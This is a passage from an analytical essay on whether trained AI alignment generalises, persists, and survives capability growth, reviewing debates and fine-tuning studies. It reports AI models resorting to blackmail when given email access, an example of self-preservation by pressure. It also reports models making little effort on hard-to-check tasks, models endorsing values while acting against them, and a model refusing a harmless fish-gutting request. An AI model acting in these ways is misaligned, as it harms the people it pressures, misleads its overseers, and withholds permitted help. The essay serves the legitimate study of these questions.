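On this view, Millidge's side assumes that the AI firmly wants what its developers intended, while Soares's side asks whether it does. This explains why people can watch the same models and still disagree. The pessimistic claim is also hard to test, since Byrnes thinks the decisive change has not happened yet. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's post, similarly stresses that his claim is about what happens as capabilities grow, not simply about existing systems. Byrnes remains pessimistic and expects a qualitatively different kind of AI to come next, according to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*.

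### Reach, reliability and survival

"Generalises further" can mean at least three things. Reach is how far the effect of one piece of training extends beyond its domain. Reliability is how consistently a trait appears in new situations, whatever training produced it. Survival is whether the trait lasts when the system becomes much more capable.

Reach, reliability and survival don't always go together. The transfer ratio measures reach by comparing changes inside and outside the training domain. Reliability is how often a model of a given ability behaves honestly in a new situation, and survival depends on whether that rate stays high when the model becomes much more capable. If training raises honesty from 10% to 50% both inside and outside its domain, the transfer ratio is 1, but the model is still dishonest half the time. A model that developers have trained separately in every domain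 may be honest almost everywhere, even if no single piece of training had much effect outside its own domain.

The experiments on insecure code, bad advice and mathematics mostly measure reach. Dispositions often reach further than skills, though the size of the difference depends on how researchers calculate it. Soares's claim is not about reach, but one of its premises is that different tasks teach the same general lessons. If they did so strongly enough, training in mathematics should have helped more with law and medicine than it did. But habits such as checking and backtracking, which are close to the lessons he has in mind, did carry over from logic puzzles to mathematics. Small fine-tuning runs may also be too limited to show the effect.

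Evidence on reliability is less favourable to alignment. Claude 4 models that had learned to behave well in chat sometimes resorted to blackmail when they had access to email. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary use. Anthropic's accounts of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest that the models are very well aligned, but the writer often found them misaligned. AI models also seemed to make little effort on writing tasks whose quality is hard to check. These are one person's impressions, but they concern the kind of task where training provides the least correction.

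In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) study reliability mathematically. They represent what developers want as a set of specific requirements and ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others. They show how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence about the represented requirements. They leave open when success extends to requirements the system has not encountered, and how to choose requirements that capture what people intend.

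Fine-tuning experiments have barely tested whether a disposition survives as a model becomes more capable. Comparisons of small and large models don't test this, because researchers train each model separately rather than following one disposition as a single model improves. The closest evidence, from studies that continue training after instilling a disposition, is mixed. The benefits of Anthropic's documents about good conduct persisted through later reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's documents made little difference to behaviour in realistic conversations after training on mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents designed methods to reduce deception and other failures, did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

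Tests on current models may also be limited in what they can show about whether alignment survives. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. The harder problem is ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check.

### The wrong disposition may spread

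Yudkowsky and Soares responded to emergent misalignment in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the result minor good news because, if bad behaviour spreads from one area to others, good behaviour may too, which could make relatively weak AI systems more useful than the two had expected.

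They doubt that this will help with much more capable systems, partly because a quality could spread perfectly and still only resemble goodness. For instance, a direction in a model's activations might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They mention that Llama 2 once refused to explain how to gut a fish because this was not an ethical activity.

Steering experiments can't rule this out. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a 2026 interview with Owain Evans, notes that a persona vector gives researchers control over behaviour without explaining a model's full conception of something as complex as evil. So a vector that raises scores on today's tests of goodness may not produce good behaviour in situations the tests don't cover. This objection applies to a good disposition's reliability as well as its survival, and researchers can partly test it now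 by looking for situations where a supposedly good disposition leads to bad choices.

### Easy to instil, easy to overwrite

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a little training can make a model profess good values or bad ones. Wang and colleagues repaired misaligned models easily, which supports this.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly a model holds a motivation it has learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading voyages, either by following a charter of seven rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained the base model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general training as an assistant, the model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motivations led to the same choice. When the two motivations later conflicted,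 the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, and less often as doing so became more expensive. Yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a Gemma model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew anyway. A model can evidently learn a set of values, and even endorse them, without acting on them, which is the weak point in Millidge's argument.

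The 2% figure overstates how fragile the motivation was. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motivations equally well, so in the final stage only the 164 conflicting examples gave evidence about which motivation to follow. But when 10% of the examples favoured each motivation and the rest were neutral, both still weakened.

Bad dispositions were not clearly more robust. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers made the profitable choice 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter. The charter was also fictional, so nothing in the original pretraining supported it. Honesty might be harder to train away, because human writing discusses it constantly.

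The same study provides evidence on reliability. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's rules in the final stage and left out the other two, which appeared only in the earlier documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control trained without the documents. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. By contrast, the models learned the five demonstrated rules fully even without the documents.

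### How far good dispositions resist change

A disposition that affects every domain may still be hard to remove, because how broadly it applies is separate from how well it withstands later training. In the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, rewarding good conduct improved behaviour well beyond the training data. It also seemed to limit how far misconduct spread after later training on bad medical advice.

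This is a good reply to the claim that only bad dispositions spread, and it weakens the claim that whatever spreads easily must be easy to overwrite. It doesn't show that good conduct is inherently stable. The researchers acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning might entrench a model's conduct regardless of what it rewards, which would mean it could entrench bad conduct too.

The result also has little bearing on survival as Soares and Byrnes understand it, because training on bad medical advice changes a model's conduct without making the model more capable. A closer test would be to instil a good disposition in one of two copies of a model, train both on difficult, unrelated tasks until they could solve problems they couldn't solve before, and then compare their conduct. If the difference disappeared as ability grew, that would support Soares, even though the disposition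 had spread widely at first. If it lasted, Millidge's position would look stronger, but Byrnes could still object that the researchers had chosen every task and that neither copy had been free to develop its own ideas.
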